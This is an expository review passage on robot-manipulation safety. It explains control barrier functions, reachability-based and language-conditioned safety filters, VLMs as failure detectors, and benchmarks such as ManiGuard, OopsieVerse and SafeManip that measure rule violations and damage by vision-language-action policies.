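A formula with a few features extends to new states more predictably. If the arm has learned to stay 30 centimetres from the laptop, it will do so wherever the laptop is. But if the feature is the distance to the nearest object, the same clearance will apply to every object, as it does in ReKep.

The method may also be unable to represent the true constraint, for example because the state doesn't record whether a tilted cup is full. Suppose a tilted cup appears in 100 labelled segments, and in 60 of them it is empty and nothing else goes wrong. Chirra and colleagues' classifier then gives the tilt a 60% probability of being safe and a cost of 0. The robot may pour coffee on the table without incurring any cost, and the method gives no warning. The guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes that safety depends only on the recorded state and action.

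With Li and colleagues' method, a mismatch between predicted and labelled violations could reveal such a problem, but not its cause. The equivalent problem for Lin and Brown's method is a group of users who don't share the safety rule. The method would learn that group's behaviour along with everyone else's, and the second policy could select that behaviour whenever it earned more reward.

Of the four algorithms, only Xie and colleagues' is designed to report that no constraint in its class fits. But a mistaken or late push can produce the same report, so the engineer still has to find the cause. If a feature is missing, adding it may solve the problem, but each added feature raises the number of corrections the person may have to give.

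## Enforcing safety conditions stated in words while the robot works

Training builds safety conditions into a policy, so a user who wants to add one later, such as "don't carry the cup over the laptop", normally needs a new policy. Adding the condition to the instruction doesn't reliably work. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) told a VLA to open a drawer without touching anything else. It picked up a bowl and put it on top of the drawer, probably because its training data contained no such conditions.

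A *safety filter* is a separate controller that replaces the policy's proposed action when that action would lead into the *failure set*, the states that a safety condition forbids. It lets other actions through and leaves the policy unchanged. A filter intervenes before a rule is broken, whereas an automaton monitor only reports the violation. A filter also applies to every state the robot reaches, while a constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total of violations.

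*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that an override can take a VLA away from the behaviour in its demonstrations, and an unchanged policy may not be able to continue from there.

### Slowing down near a forbidden region

Research on filters describes the failure set with a function *h* that is negative inside the set. This reverses the sign convention for constraint functions, which are at most 0 when a condition holds. If the cup must stay at least 10 centimetres from the laptop, *h* is the distance in centimetres minus 10.

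A *control barrier function* is a function *h* that a filter uses to limit how fast the robot may approach the failure set. If the policy proposes the command *u*₀, the filter solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u)\ge -\alpha\,h(s)$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*, and α is a positive number. With α = 1 per second, an arm 30 centimetres from the laptop may approach it at up to 20 centimetres per second. At 12 centimetres, the limit is 2 centimetres per second. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so an arm that starts outside the failure set never enters it. The filter changes the command as little as possible, so it slows the approach but leaves sideways motion alone. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the technique as computationally fast and minimally invasive, and notes that researchers have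 recently combined it with VLAs.

This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A heavy arm needs some distance to brake, so it may be unable to obey the limit. The function *h* would then have to account for the arm's speed, which is difficult to do by hand for a complicated robot.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes which states still leave the robot a way to avoid failure. It gives each state the value

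$$V(s)=\min\Bigl(h(s),\ \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the next state after action *a*. This is the value that Xue and colleagues estimate, with the sign reversed: the lowest *h* that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means, in the words of *When World Models Lie* (2026), that the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts".

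Suppose an arm moves towards the laptop through five states and can either brake or go on. In states A and B, it is slow enough for braking to keep it where it is. In C and D, it is too fast, so both actions lead to the next state. The calculation starts with *V* = *h* and applies the equation repeatedly:

| State | *h* (cm) | Brake leads to | Go leads to | *V* after one pass | *V* after two passes |
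|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | A | B | 30 | 30 |
| B | 20 | B | C | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | D | D | 2 | −5 |
| D | 2 | E | E | −5 | −5 |
| E | −5 | E | E | −5 | −5 |

Further passes change nothing. In C, the cup is still 10 centimetres outside the forbidden zone, but *V* is −5 because the arm can no longer stop in time. A filter that checked only *h* would let the arm move from B to C, whereas a reachability filter makes it brake at B.

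The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. Any value of *V*(B) between −5 and 20 satisfies it. Learning algorithms therefore use a discounted version that has only one solution:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\min\Bigl(h(s),\ \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The discount factor γ has to be close to 1. With γ = 0.99, *V*(C) is −4.8, so the filter still classifies C as unsafe, but with γ = 0.5 the value rises to 4.25 and the filter would treat C as safe. Tabbara and colleagues start training at 0.5 and apparently finish at 0.99.

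### Deriving conditions from a labelled scene

Both kinds of filter need a failure set. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives it from common-sense conditions, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop. The software combines 50 to 200 colour and depth images into a 3D map and labels each object. GPT-4o then answers separate questions about the held object and each object in the scene: which of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" or "around", would be unsafe, whether the arm should approach with extra caution, and whether it may rotate what it holds.

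The software turns "above the laptop" into a barrier function by copying the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fitting a smooth shape around both sets of points. This shape forms a forbidden column over the laptop. When GPT-4o recommends caution, the filter uses a smaller α, so the arm approaches the column more slowly. The software adds no column when the robot is carrying a dry sponge, so the sponge may pass over the laptop.

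GPT-4o found 99% of the conditions in a data set of over 50 reference conditions, but only 60% of the conditions it generated were correct. When it had to list all conditions in one answer, it found 78%, and 29% of those it generated were correct. Most of the errors are overly cautious, so the robot will sometimes avoid harmless places. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so accuracy may be lower in new scenes.

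They tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered through 40 trajectories. When the arm carried a cup of water over a scene with books, it violated some constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter and in 65% with a filter that accounted only for collisions and the arm's own limits. With the full filter, none of the 40 trajectories had a violation. These figures count only violations of the conditions that GPT-4o generated, so they exclude violations of any condition it missed.

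The filter enforces the rule about keeping the cup upright less strictly. A strict limit on rotation could leave the filter with no permissible command, so Brunke and colleagues instead add a penalty for rotation to the quantity the filter minimises. The filter can therefore allow some tilt to follow the proposed command more closely. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge, but the penalty does not guarantee that the cup stays within 30 degrees.

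### Recomputing the safe region after an instruction

Users may also have their own conditions, such as keeping the robot off an expensive rug. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a person state such a condition while a wheeled robot is driving. An object detector that accepts free text draws boxes around the matching objects in the camera image. The software uses depth readings to project the boxes onto the floor, adds those areas to the failure set and recomputes the reachability values.

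A new obstacle usually affects only nearby states, so the software starts from the previous values instead of computing them all from scratch, which would take too long. The update still took about three seconds in one test, long enough for the simulated robot to travel about 3 metres at its top speed of 1 metre per second.

In a simulated room with a workout area, the filter kept the robot out of the area when the instruction came 6 or 9 seconds into the drive. At 12 seconds, it was too late to keep the robot out, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible. A planner given the same information without a filter failed when the instruction came at 9 seconds, because it slowed the robot but couldn't turn it fast enough.

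When the instruction came at the start, only the robot with the language-informed filter avoided both the forbidden area and ordinary obstacles, in two simulated homes and in a real test with caution tape. In the real test, a planner given the instruction without the filter avoided the taped-off area but hit physical obstacles. The filter was in control 24% and 62% of the time in the two homes and 29% in the real test. With the filter, the real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 seconds for a planner that drove through the taped-off area. The tests covered only a few scenes, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

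The wording of an instruction affected how much space the robot avoided. The detected area was 0.83 times the true area for "floormat and weights" but 4.04 times the true area for "exercise station", where it covered most of the room. Under the published update rule, each instruction can only add to the failure set, so a user cannot lift a restriction.

The robot's state is its position on the floor and its heading. Classical reachability methods work with such low-dimensional states, but the state of a robot arm that handles objects has many more dimensions.

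### Learning the failure set from images

*Latent safety filters* replace the explicit state with a learned summary of camera images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use one to stop an arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. A spill is hard to define with a formula, but a person can recognise one in a picture, so the researchers train a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe and use its output as *h*. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts how each action changes the summary, replaces *f*. Reinforcement learning then estimates *V* from the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills while it learns.

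The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% for a policy trained by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues also report that, in simulation, the filter avoided failures while reducing task completion less than soft constraints or training with a constrained Markov decision process did.

Each such filter enforces one fixed condition. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the condition with an image while the robot is working. Tabbara and colleagues use text instead, so a single filter can enforce "avoid the milk box" in one rollout and "avoid the wine bottle" in the next.

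### One filter for many conditions

Tabbara and colleagues' filter summarizes the scene with the vision-language part of π₀.₅, an existing VLA. This network processes two camera images, the written condition and the arm's own measurements together. A second network estimates *Q*, the value that remains after a proposed action. If *Q* is too low, the filter samples alternative actions and picks the one closest to the proposal among those with a high enough *Q*.

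During training, *h* comes from formulas rather than from the text. The researchers wrote a formula for each type of condition and evaluated it with exact positions from the simulator. For "avoid the milk box", *h* is the distance between the box and the nearest part of the arm or held object, minus a threshold. The filter therefore learns to connect words with objects, but the researchers' formula defines what "avoid" means.

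The three simulated tasks were putting a block in a goal area, wiping dirt off a table and stacking three or four blocks in a given order. Simple controllers that ignored the conditions proposed the actions. Tabbara and colleagues compared the general filter with specialised filters, each trained for a single condition. In the stacking tasks, a violation means that the robot grasped a wrong block or none at all. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed. With camera images as input, the results over 50 scenes were:

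| Task | Filter | Rollouts with a violation | Task success | Time steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | None | 76% | 100% | – |
| | Specialised | 56% | 54% | 19% |
| | General | 46% | 40% | 18% |
| Wipe a table | None | 84% | 62% | – |
| | Specialised | 58% | 6% | 18% |
| | General | 72% | 6% | 13% |
| Stack three blocks | None | 100% | 0% | – |
| | Specialised | 26% | 34% | 40% |
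| | General | 20% | 52% | 32% |
| Stack four blocks | None | 100% | 0% | – |
| | Specialised | 50% | 2% | 72% |
| | General | 36% | 0% | 69% |

The general filter had fewer violations than the specialised ones in three of the four settings, although a difference of 10 percentage points is only five scenes. Each filter takes three to five days to train on a powerful graphics processor, and the general filter avoids the need to train another for every new condition.

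Neither kind of filter made the robot safe, and both often prevented it from doing its job. In the wiping task, the general filter reduced violations by 12 percentage points, but the robot removed almost no dirt. The controller kept following its fixed plan, so the arm jittered in front of the obstacle as the filter repeatedly blocked it. A policy that could find another route might do better.

Poor vision explains only part of the violations. When the filters received exact object positions, the violation rate for moving a block was still 48% with specialised filters and 46% with the general one. For wiping, the rates were 18% and 48%, respectively. The failure set and object positions were correct in those runs, so the remaining errors came from the learned values and the choice of actions.

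Override rates are high in the stacking tasks because the failure set is unusual. It contains every position in which the gripper isn't above the correct block, so the arm starts inside it and the filter has to move the arm out. The filter therefore does part of the task as well as preventing accidents.

### Unseen conditions and slow computation

A filter could also reduce collisions by keeping the arm away from everything. To test this, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one in the condition. The controller drove the arm towards the named object in one run and towards the other object in another. The percentages of runs in which the arm touched the object were:

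| Task and objects | Named object | Unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Move a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Move a block, unseen objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wipe a table, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wipe a table, unseen objects | 56% | 70% |

The filter clearly distinguished between the two when the objects were familiar. With unseen objects in the block-moving task, the difference fell from 48 to 8 percentage points, so the condition had little effect on which object the arm avoided.

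Transfer was better in the stacking tasks. With new colours, the robot followed the order in 82% of rollouts with three blocks, about as often as before, but in 44% with four blocks, down from 64%. When the condition named a cube but the scene contained a cylinder of the stated colour, the filter often guided the arm to the cylinder, and the robot followed the order in 64% of rollouts. Tabbara and colleagues note that a user might prefer the filter to refuse here. The new conditions were all of the same types as those in training, so the tests don't cover new types such as "don't spill".

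The filter is also too slow for the robot it controls. Choosing an action takes about 220 milliseconds, while the controller needs one every 50 milliseconds. The simulator waits for each action, but a real robot would keep moving. Executing the learned safe action directly takes 43 milliseconds, but it reduced success at stacking three blocks from 52% to 33%.

### Vision-language models as failure detectors

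If a VLM could tell from an image whether a robot had broken a condition, nobody would have to write *h* for each type of condition. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven VLMs on 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that didn't. The condition named one or two objects to avoid, and a violation included touching them indirectly or knocking them over. The last column of the table shows how often an alarm would be correct if only 2% of images showed a violation:

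| Model | Violations detected | Safe images recognised | Accuracy in the test | Correct alarms at 2% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% | 12% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | No alarms |

Even the most accurate model missed 44% of the violations. Qwen3-VL-8B classified every image as safe and still scored 50%. Using ten-frame sequences didn't help, and Gemini detected only 37.6% of the violations in them. The models also did poorly on simpler questions. Gemini identified the object in the gripper 74% of the time, and most of the others less than half the time. The test did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the best translators in Schön and colleagues' comparison, so newer models may do better.

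The images came from 5,000 simulated trajectories, of which 88.6% contained at least one violation. Tabbara and colleagues deliberately placed obstacles where collisions were likely. This provides plenty of examples, but a robot in normal use should fail much less often, which changes what an alarm means. If *p* is the share of states that are failures, the probability that an alarm is correct is

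$$\frac{p\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

where sensitivity is the share of failures that the detector catches and specificity is the share of safe states that it recognises.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 90% of safe states, and 20 of 1,000 states are failures. It catches 18 failures but also raises false alarms for 98 of the 980 safe states, so only about 16% of its 116 alarms are correct. If 88.6% of the cases were failures, as with the trajectories in the data set, nearly 99% of alarms would be correct. In the balanced image test, the figure would be 90%. The detector's error rates are the same in all three situations, but most of its interruptions would be unnecessary only in the first.

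When a VLM's labels define *h*, both missed failures and false alarms affect how the filter treats other states. If the VLM labels the collision in state E of the five-state example as safe, *V* becomes positive in C, D and E, so the filter lets the arm drive into the laptop. If it labels a harmless state as a failure, the filter blocks that state and every state from which the robot can't avoid reaching it.

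*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports similar results from testing 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 manipulation attempts. The best detector averaged 77% accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. However, the detectors judged whether the robot had completed its task, not whether it had broken a safety rule.

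A filter must also predict danger before it occurs. The CLIP scores that Tetteh and Fleming used as training costs failed to predict collisions. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq (2026) tests general-purpose VLMs on video and motion data from three robot case studies. He concludes, more positively, that they can support early warning, but that the best configuration depends on whether accuracy, reliable confidence or timely warning matters most.

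### Which guarantees survive learning

Filters can offer guarantees that trained policies can't, but each guarantee depends on the parts from which the filter is built:

| Filter | Source of the failure set | Source of the barrier or value function | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | GPT-4o's answers and a 3D map | A formula and a known model of the arm | The arm stays out of the mapped regions if the map is accurate, nothing else moves and a permissible command exists |
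| Santos and colleagues | Detected boxes | Numerical calculation with a known model of the robot | The robot stays out of the detected areas if the update finishes in time |
| Nakamura and colleagues | A learned classifier | Learning within a world model | The robot does its best to avoid what the classifier calls failure, as far as the world model predicts it |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Formulas during training | Learning in a simulator | No guarantee |

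Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved latent filter would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the classifier and the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example where the training data don't show the robot entering the failure set. A filter that relies on the world model's predictions may then fail to detect that the robot is about to enter it.

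A statistical guarantee is still possible. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) considers a filter that gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. A *hazard* is an action after which a backup policy can't reliably bring the robot to safety. Engineers collect *n* hazards not used in training and set the threshold to the *k*-th smallest of their scores, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down. The filter then accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ.

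With 99 hazards and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold. This *conformal* bound holds even if the score is poor, but the engineers must finalize the score and the image encoder before they see the 99 hazards. The filter also needs a backup policy that keeps the robot safe after a refusal.

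The bound applies to a single hazardous proposal. If a policy proposes 20 hazards in one rollout and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as 64%. The bound also does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses, so a filter that refuses everything satisfies it.

How cautious the filter has to be depends partly on the encoder. If the encoder gives a full cup and an empty one the same summary, the filter must treat them alike, so it can prevent spills only by also refusing to tilt the empty cup. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues group examples with similar summaries and actions, then calculate the share of safe examples whose group also contains a hazard. If that share is 30%, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 30% of the safe examples to catch every recorded hazard. In their navigation test,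 a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest share. At the same δ, its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals.

Conditions stated in words make such a bound harder to obtain, because the condition determines which actions are hazards. Engineers can't use hazards collected for "avoid the milk box" to set the threshold for "avoid the wine bottle". They could collect hazards across many conditions, but the bound would then hold only on average over similar conditions, not for the one a user has just added.

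## Measuring whether a satisfied specification is what was wanted

Even a perfect safety filter protects only against the specified failure set. If that set leaves out breaking the vase, the robot can satisfy its specification on every trip and still break the vase. Whether a robot does what a person wants therefore depends on how well the specification matches the person's objective and how well the robot's behaviour matches the specification.

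### Five kinds of mismatch

A condition may be missing from the specification, wrongly stated, tied to the wrong object, given the wrong threshold, or correct but not enforced. For an arm that carries a full cup to a coaster, past a laptop and a vase, the five look like this:

| Mismatch | Example | Measurement that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | No rule mentions the vase, and the arm knocks it over | A damage measure or human verdicts that don't depend on the rules |
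| Wrongly stated | The cup must be upright at the end, but not on the way | Comparison with a reference formula, or rollouts on which the rule and a person disagree |
| Wrong object | The rule about the laptop refers to a closed book | Comparison of the robot's object labels with the true ones |
| Wrong threshold | The limit is 30 degrees, but the cup is full to the brim | Human verdicts on rollouts just inside and just outside the limit |
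| Not enforced | The limit is right, but the arm tips the cup by 40 degrees | A monitor that applies the rule to every rollout |

In all five cases the cup can still end up on its coaster, so a test that checks only the final state counts the rollout as a success. Measuring task success reveals a mismatch only when the mismatch keeps the robot from its goal, as when the robot mistakes a napkin for the coaster.

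A monitor built from the robot's own specification detects only failures to enforce that specification, because it contains the same errors. Missing conditions are especially easy to overlook. For example, Ishihara and colleagues noticed their robot's faster leg swings only because they also measured joint speed. Siu and colleagues' participants showed that reading a formula is an unreliable way to find a wrongly stated rule. Developers often discover wrong objects by inspecting failed trials, but this misses wrong objects in trials that succeeded anyway.

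### Rules that are independent of the goal

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured enforcement on a large scale. Their benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks for a single arm, in six families. Each task has a goal and a separate safety rule in temporal logic, and a robot can achieve either without the other. The last column of the table gives the range across four fine-tuned VLAs of *safe success*, the share of rollouts that complete the task and break no rule:

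| Family | Tasks | Safety rule | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter: fetch an object from among tableware | 55 | Knock over or drop nothing; in 26 of the tasks, also spill no liquid | 26.7–81.2% |
| Cabinet: put an object in a drawer | 35 | Don't topple or drop the object or the obstacle in the drawer's path | 0–1.9% |
| Lid: cap a container and move it | 30 | Keep the container on the table until the lid is on, and never drop it | 0–10.0% |
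| Stack: take objects from a stack | 28 | Topple or drop nothing | 0–20.2% |
| Jar: close a jar and move it | 26 | Keep the jar on the table until it is closed, and never drop or tip it | 0–26.9% |
| Dusty: wipe a container and pour food into it | 26 | Never touch or drop the food | 0–1.3% |

An automaton checks each rule at every step, using exact positions and contacts from the simulator. It never stops the robot, so a rollout can break a rule and still complete the task. The rules for lids and jars use the weak until operator, so a robot that does nothing satisfies them.

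The researchers chose the thresholds by hand. An object counts as upright if it tilts at most 45 degrees in the clutter and cabinet tasks, 30 degrees in the stack and jar tasks, and 15 degrees if it holds liquid. Liquid counts as spilled if more than 15% of the simulated liquid has left the container. A robot therefore passes if it spills a tenth of a drink or shoves a glass across the table without toppling it.

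Peng and colleagues tested three VLAs as released and four after fine-tuning. They ran each task three times in its original scene and three times with each of four changes made separately: a recoloured target object, a reworded instruction, moved objects and a different room. Each policy completed 3,000 of these rollouts, and further tests brought the study's total to more than 23,000.

A motion planner generated the 40 demonstrations per task used for fine-tuning. Each demonstration had to complete the task and pass the same monitor that later graded the policies. So if a rule omits a condition, neither the selection of training data nor the test checks for it.

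### Inaction counts as safe

An overall safety rate can mislead because it counts a rollout as safe even if the robot touches nothing relevant to the task. A rollout is *engaged* once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. Before fine-tuning, π₀.₅, one of the VLAs, engaged an object in 248 of the 600 rollouts with unchanged scenes and broke a rule in 134 of those 248. The other 352 rollouts all counted as safe, which brought the overall safety rate to 78% (466 of 600).

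After fine-tuning, the policy engaged an object in 502 rollouts and broke a rule in 105 of them. The number that looked safe rose only from 466 to 495, or 82.5%. But the number in which the robot touched something and broke no rule rose from 114 to 397. The overall violation rate hides this because it is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged})$$

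For π₀.₅, the product changed from 0.41 × 0.54 ≈ 0.22 to 0.84 × 0.21 ≈ 0.18. The robot handled objects much more safely, but it also handled them twice as often. For two other policies, the overall rate even moved in the wrong direction:

| Policy | Task success | Safe success | Engaged | Violations when engaged | Looked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, as released | 1.8% | 0.3% | 41.3% | 54.0% | 77.7% |
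| π₀.₅, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 29.8% | 83.7% | 20.9% | 82.5% |
| π₀, as released | 0.7% | 0.2% | 56.3% | 29.6% | 83.3% |
| π₀, fine-tuned | 32.0% | 27.0% | 95.8% | 24.8% | 76.2% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 0% | 0% | 33.0% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 9.5% | 7.5% | 88.7% | 42.1% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 19.7% | 15.5% | 87.0% | 32.2% | 72.0% |

SmolVLA had started to act, and it broke the rules somewhat less often when it did. The last column makes this change look like a decline because the score there fell from 83.2% to 62.7%.

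The violation rate among engaged rollouts is also flawed, because a policy that brushes against a cup and then freezes counts as engaged and safe. Of the 397 rollouts in which the fine-tuned π₀.₅ engaged an object and broke no rule, only 179 completed the task. Safe success excludes the rest, but it does not distinguish a harmless failure from one that smashes a jar, so the two measures work best together.

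### Successes that broke a rule

Across the four fine-tuned policies, between 6% and 21% of successful rollouts broke a safety rule. The clutter tasks lower these averages considerably, because they supply most of the successes and no policy ever broke a rule in them in simulation. In the other five task families, the shares were much higher: 12 of 59 successes for π₀.₅ (20%), 30 of 58 for π₀ (52%), 25 of 33 for GR00T (76%) and 12 of 13 for SmolVLA (92%). GR00T broke the rule in all eight lid tasks it completed.

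Leaving out clutter also changes the violation rates among engaged rollouts. For π₀, the rate falls from 51% before fine-tuning to 35% after, a much larger improvement than in the table. SmolVLA's rate barely changes, from 61% to 58%.

The monitor also records when a policy first breaks a rule. SmolVLA typically broke one almost as soon as it touched an object. In the stack tasks, the fine-tuned π₀ and π₀.₅ typically first broke one about a quarter of the way through the time remaining after first contact. An engineer could use this timing to tell a bad approach from a bad lift.

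Small changes to a task reduced safe success even though the rule stayed the same. The safe success rate of π₀.₅ dropped from 29.8% to 21.8% in a different room. For SmolVLA, rewording the instruction with synonyms cut safe successes from 45 to 3 in 600 rollouts.

### More demonstrations and explicit rules

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations per task for π₀.₅ in two families:

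| Demonstrations per task | Clutter, safe success | Cabinet, safe success | Cabinet, violations when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 72.6% |
| 8 | 63.6% | 1.0% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 3.8% | 32.4% |
| 32 | 78.2% | 1.0% | 41.9% |
| 40 | 80.0% | 0% | 29.9% |

In the cabinet tasks, the first eight demonstrations halved the violation rate, and the next 32 reduced it little further. Peng and colleagues suggest that tasks like these need different data, such as near-failures and recoveries, because none of the demonstrations shows a robot getting into trouble. This evidence covers one policy, two families and at most 40 demonstrations, so it doesn't rule out gains from a much larger set.

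In another test, they trained policies with the safety rule left out of the instruction, stated in words or stated as a formula. For the jar, the version in words said, among other things, that the jar must stay on the table until its hinge is closed. The percentages of engaged rollouts without a violation were:

| Family and policy | No rule stated | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π₀.₅ | 61.0 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
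| Jar, GR00T | 51.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Stack, π₀.₅ | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Stack, GR00T | 38.3 | 31.3 | 40.5 |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |

Stating the rule helped all three policies on the jar task, and stating it in words helped more than stating it in logic. On the stack task, neither form helped consistently. Each figure comes from fewer than 85 rollouts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

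Safe success followed a different pattern for π₀.₅. With the jar, it fell from 26.9% without the rule to 24.4% when the rule was stated in words and 14.1% when it was stated in logic. With the stack, it rose from 20.2% to 22.6% and 27.4%. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether to state the rule, depending on which of the two measures they looked at.

The formulas in the instructions also use the ordinary until symbol for weak until. This doesn't affect the monitor, which only detects when a rule is broken, but a policy that reads the formula cannot determine which meaning applies.

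### From simulation to a real arm

Peng and colleagues repeated one clutter task and a shortened cabinet task on a real arm with three of the fine-tuned policies. They tested each policy 30 times in the original scene and 30 times with a recoloured target or moved objects, and compared the results with matching simulations. Across the 12 combinations, simulated and real rates correlated strongly for task success (0.91) and safe success (0.88), but barely for violations (0.09). The simulations could be used to rank the policies by safe success, but not to predict how often they would break a rule.

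The clutter task accounts for much of the disagreement. In simulation, none of the 180 matching rollouts broke the rule. On the real arm, 4 of 90 broke it in the original scene and 53 of 90 after the changes. Task success can also be a poor guide to whether the rule was followed. The real π₀.₅ completed the task 26 times out of 30 in the original scene and never broke the rule. After the changes, it completed the task 27 times but broke the rule in 14 of them.

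A human operator scored the real rollouts, and the automaton scored the simulated ones. The real arm may have behaved worse, or the operator may have objected to contacts that the simulated rule permits, such as a hard bump that leaves a glass standing. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. If the operator also scored videos of the simulated rollouts, any disagreement with the automaton would suggest a problem with the rule or its thresholds.

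### Measuring damage

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measure harm to objects and the robot, whether or not anyone wrote a rule against the behaviour that caused it. Their software adds a health value to every object in a simulator, which starts at 100 and falls with impacts, pressure, heat, cold or contact with liquid. At each step, mechanical damage is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max\bigl(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\ 0\bigr)$$

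where *F*∥ adds up the contact forces along the object's acceleration, as in a collision, and *F*⊥ adds up the others, as when a gripper squeezes a cup. *E* is the load the object can bear, Λ sets how quickly damage accumulates beyond it, and α and β weight the two kinds of force.

Suppose a glass has *E* = 20, Λ = 0.5 and α = β = 1. If *F*∥ is 24 and *F*⊥ is 8 for one step, the load is 32 and the glass loses 6 points of health. In several of the paper's experiments, a task counts as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95, so this rollout fails. With *E* = 25, the glass would lose 3.5 points and the rollout would pass. A person has to set these values for each object, so the damage measure can have wrong thresholds, just as a rule can.

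The benchmark has 32 household tasks in two simulators. Without fine-tuning, GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of rollouts but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% and did so without damage in 8%. It moved an object from a counter to a microwave in 20%, and none of those successes caused damage. But average health in that task was 29 out of 100, so the failed attempts must have done considerable harm. The safe completion rate leaves out harm done in failed attempts, as does safe success in ManiGuard.

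Balaji and colleagues also compared policies trained on all their demonstrations with policies trained only on those with little damage. ManiGuard lacks this comparison because Peng and colleagues trained only on demonstrations that had passed their monitor, so some of the improvement they found may reflect greater skill. In Balaji and colleagues' countertop-wiping task, the policy trained on all demonstrations always completed the task but did so safely only 35% of the time. Across the five tasks, using the damage signal to select or collect demonstrations substantially raised the rate of safe completion.

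The benefit carried over to a real arm that shelved a cereal box or poured water, in 20 trials per policy. A policy trained on demonstrations collected without damage feedback completed the task safely in 5% of trials, and one trained on demonstrations filtered for damage did so in 65%. Counting unsafe completions too, the rates were similar, at 70% and 75%. People judged these trials by visible outcomes, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop, so the simulated damage must reflect at least some of what people object to.

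The rule monitor and the damage model miss different failures. ManiGuard's monitor would pass an arm that slams a cup down hard enough to crack it, provided the cup stays upright and doesn't spill too much. The damage model could catch that, even though no rule covers it. But the damage model would pass an arm that lifts an open jar without spilling or touches food with a dirty gripper, because nothing breaks. It would also pass an arm that swings a full cup over a laptop and happens not to spill, although the owner may object to the risk.

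### Checking the monitor

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, applied temporal-logic rules to 90 existing tasks in two simulators and seven policies. The rules cover matters such as collisions, unstable grips and contact with clean objects after raw food. Instead of engagement, the paper uses a finer denominator:

$$\text{violations per triggered event}=\frac{V}{N}$$

*N* is the number of times a rule becomes relevant, such as when a grasp starts, and *V* is the number of resulting violations, so a robot gets no credit for not dropping objects if it never grasps any.

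More successful policies had fewer violations per event in one simulator. In the other, they tended to have more, but with only five policies this could easily be chance. Three versions of GR00T N1.5, trained on different data, give clearer evidence. Their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but all had about 0.05 violations per event. That average combines opposite changes, as in ManiGuard's clutter tasks. The more successful versions held objects more stably but more often failed to get them into the intended container. Violation rates hardly changed for rules on collisions and on the conditions for starting an action, which made up 88% of all events.

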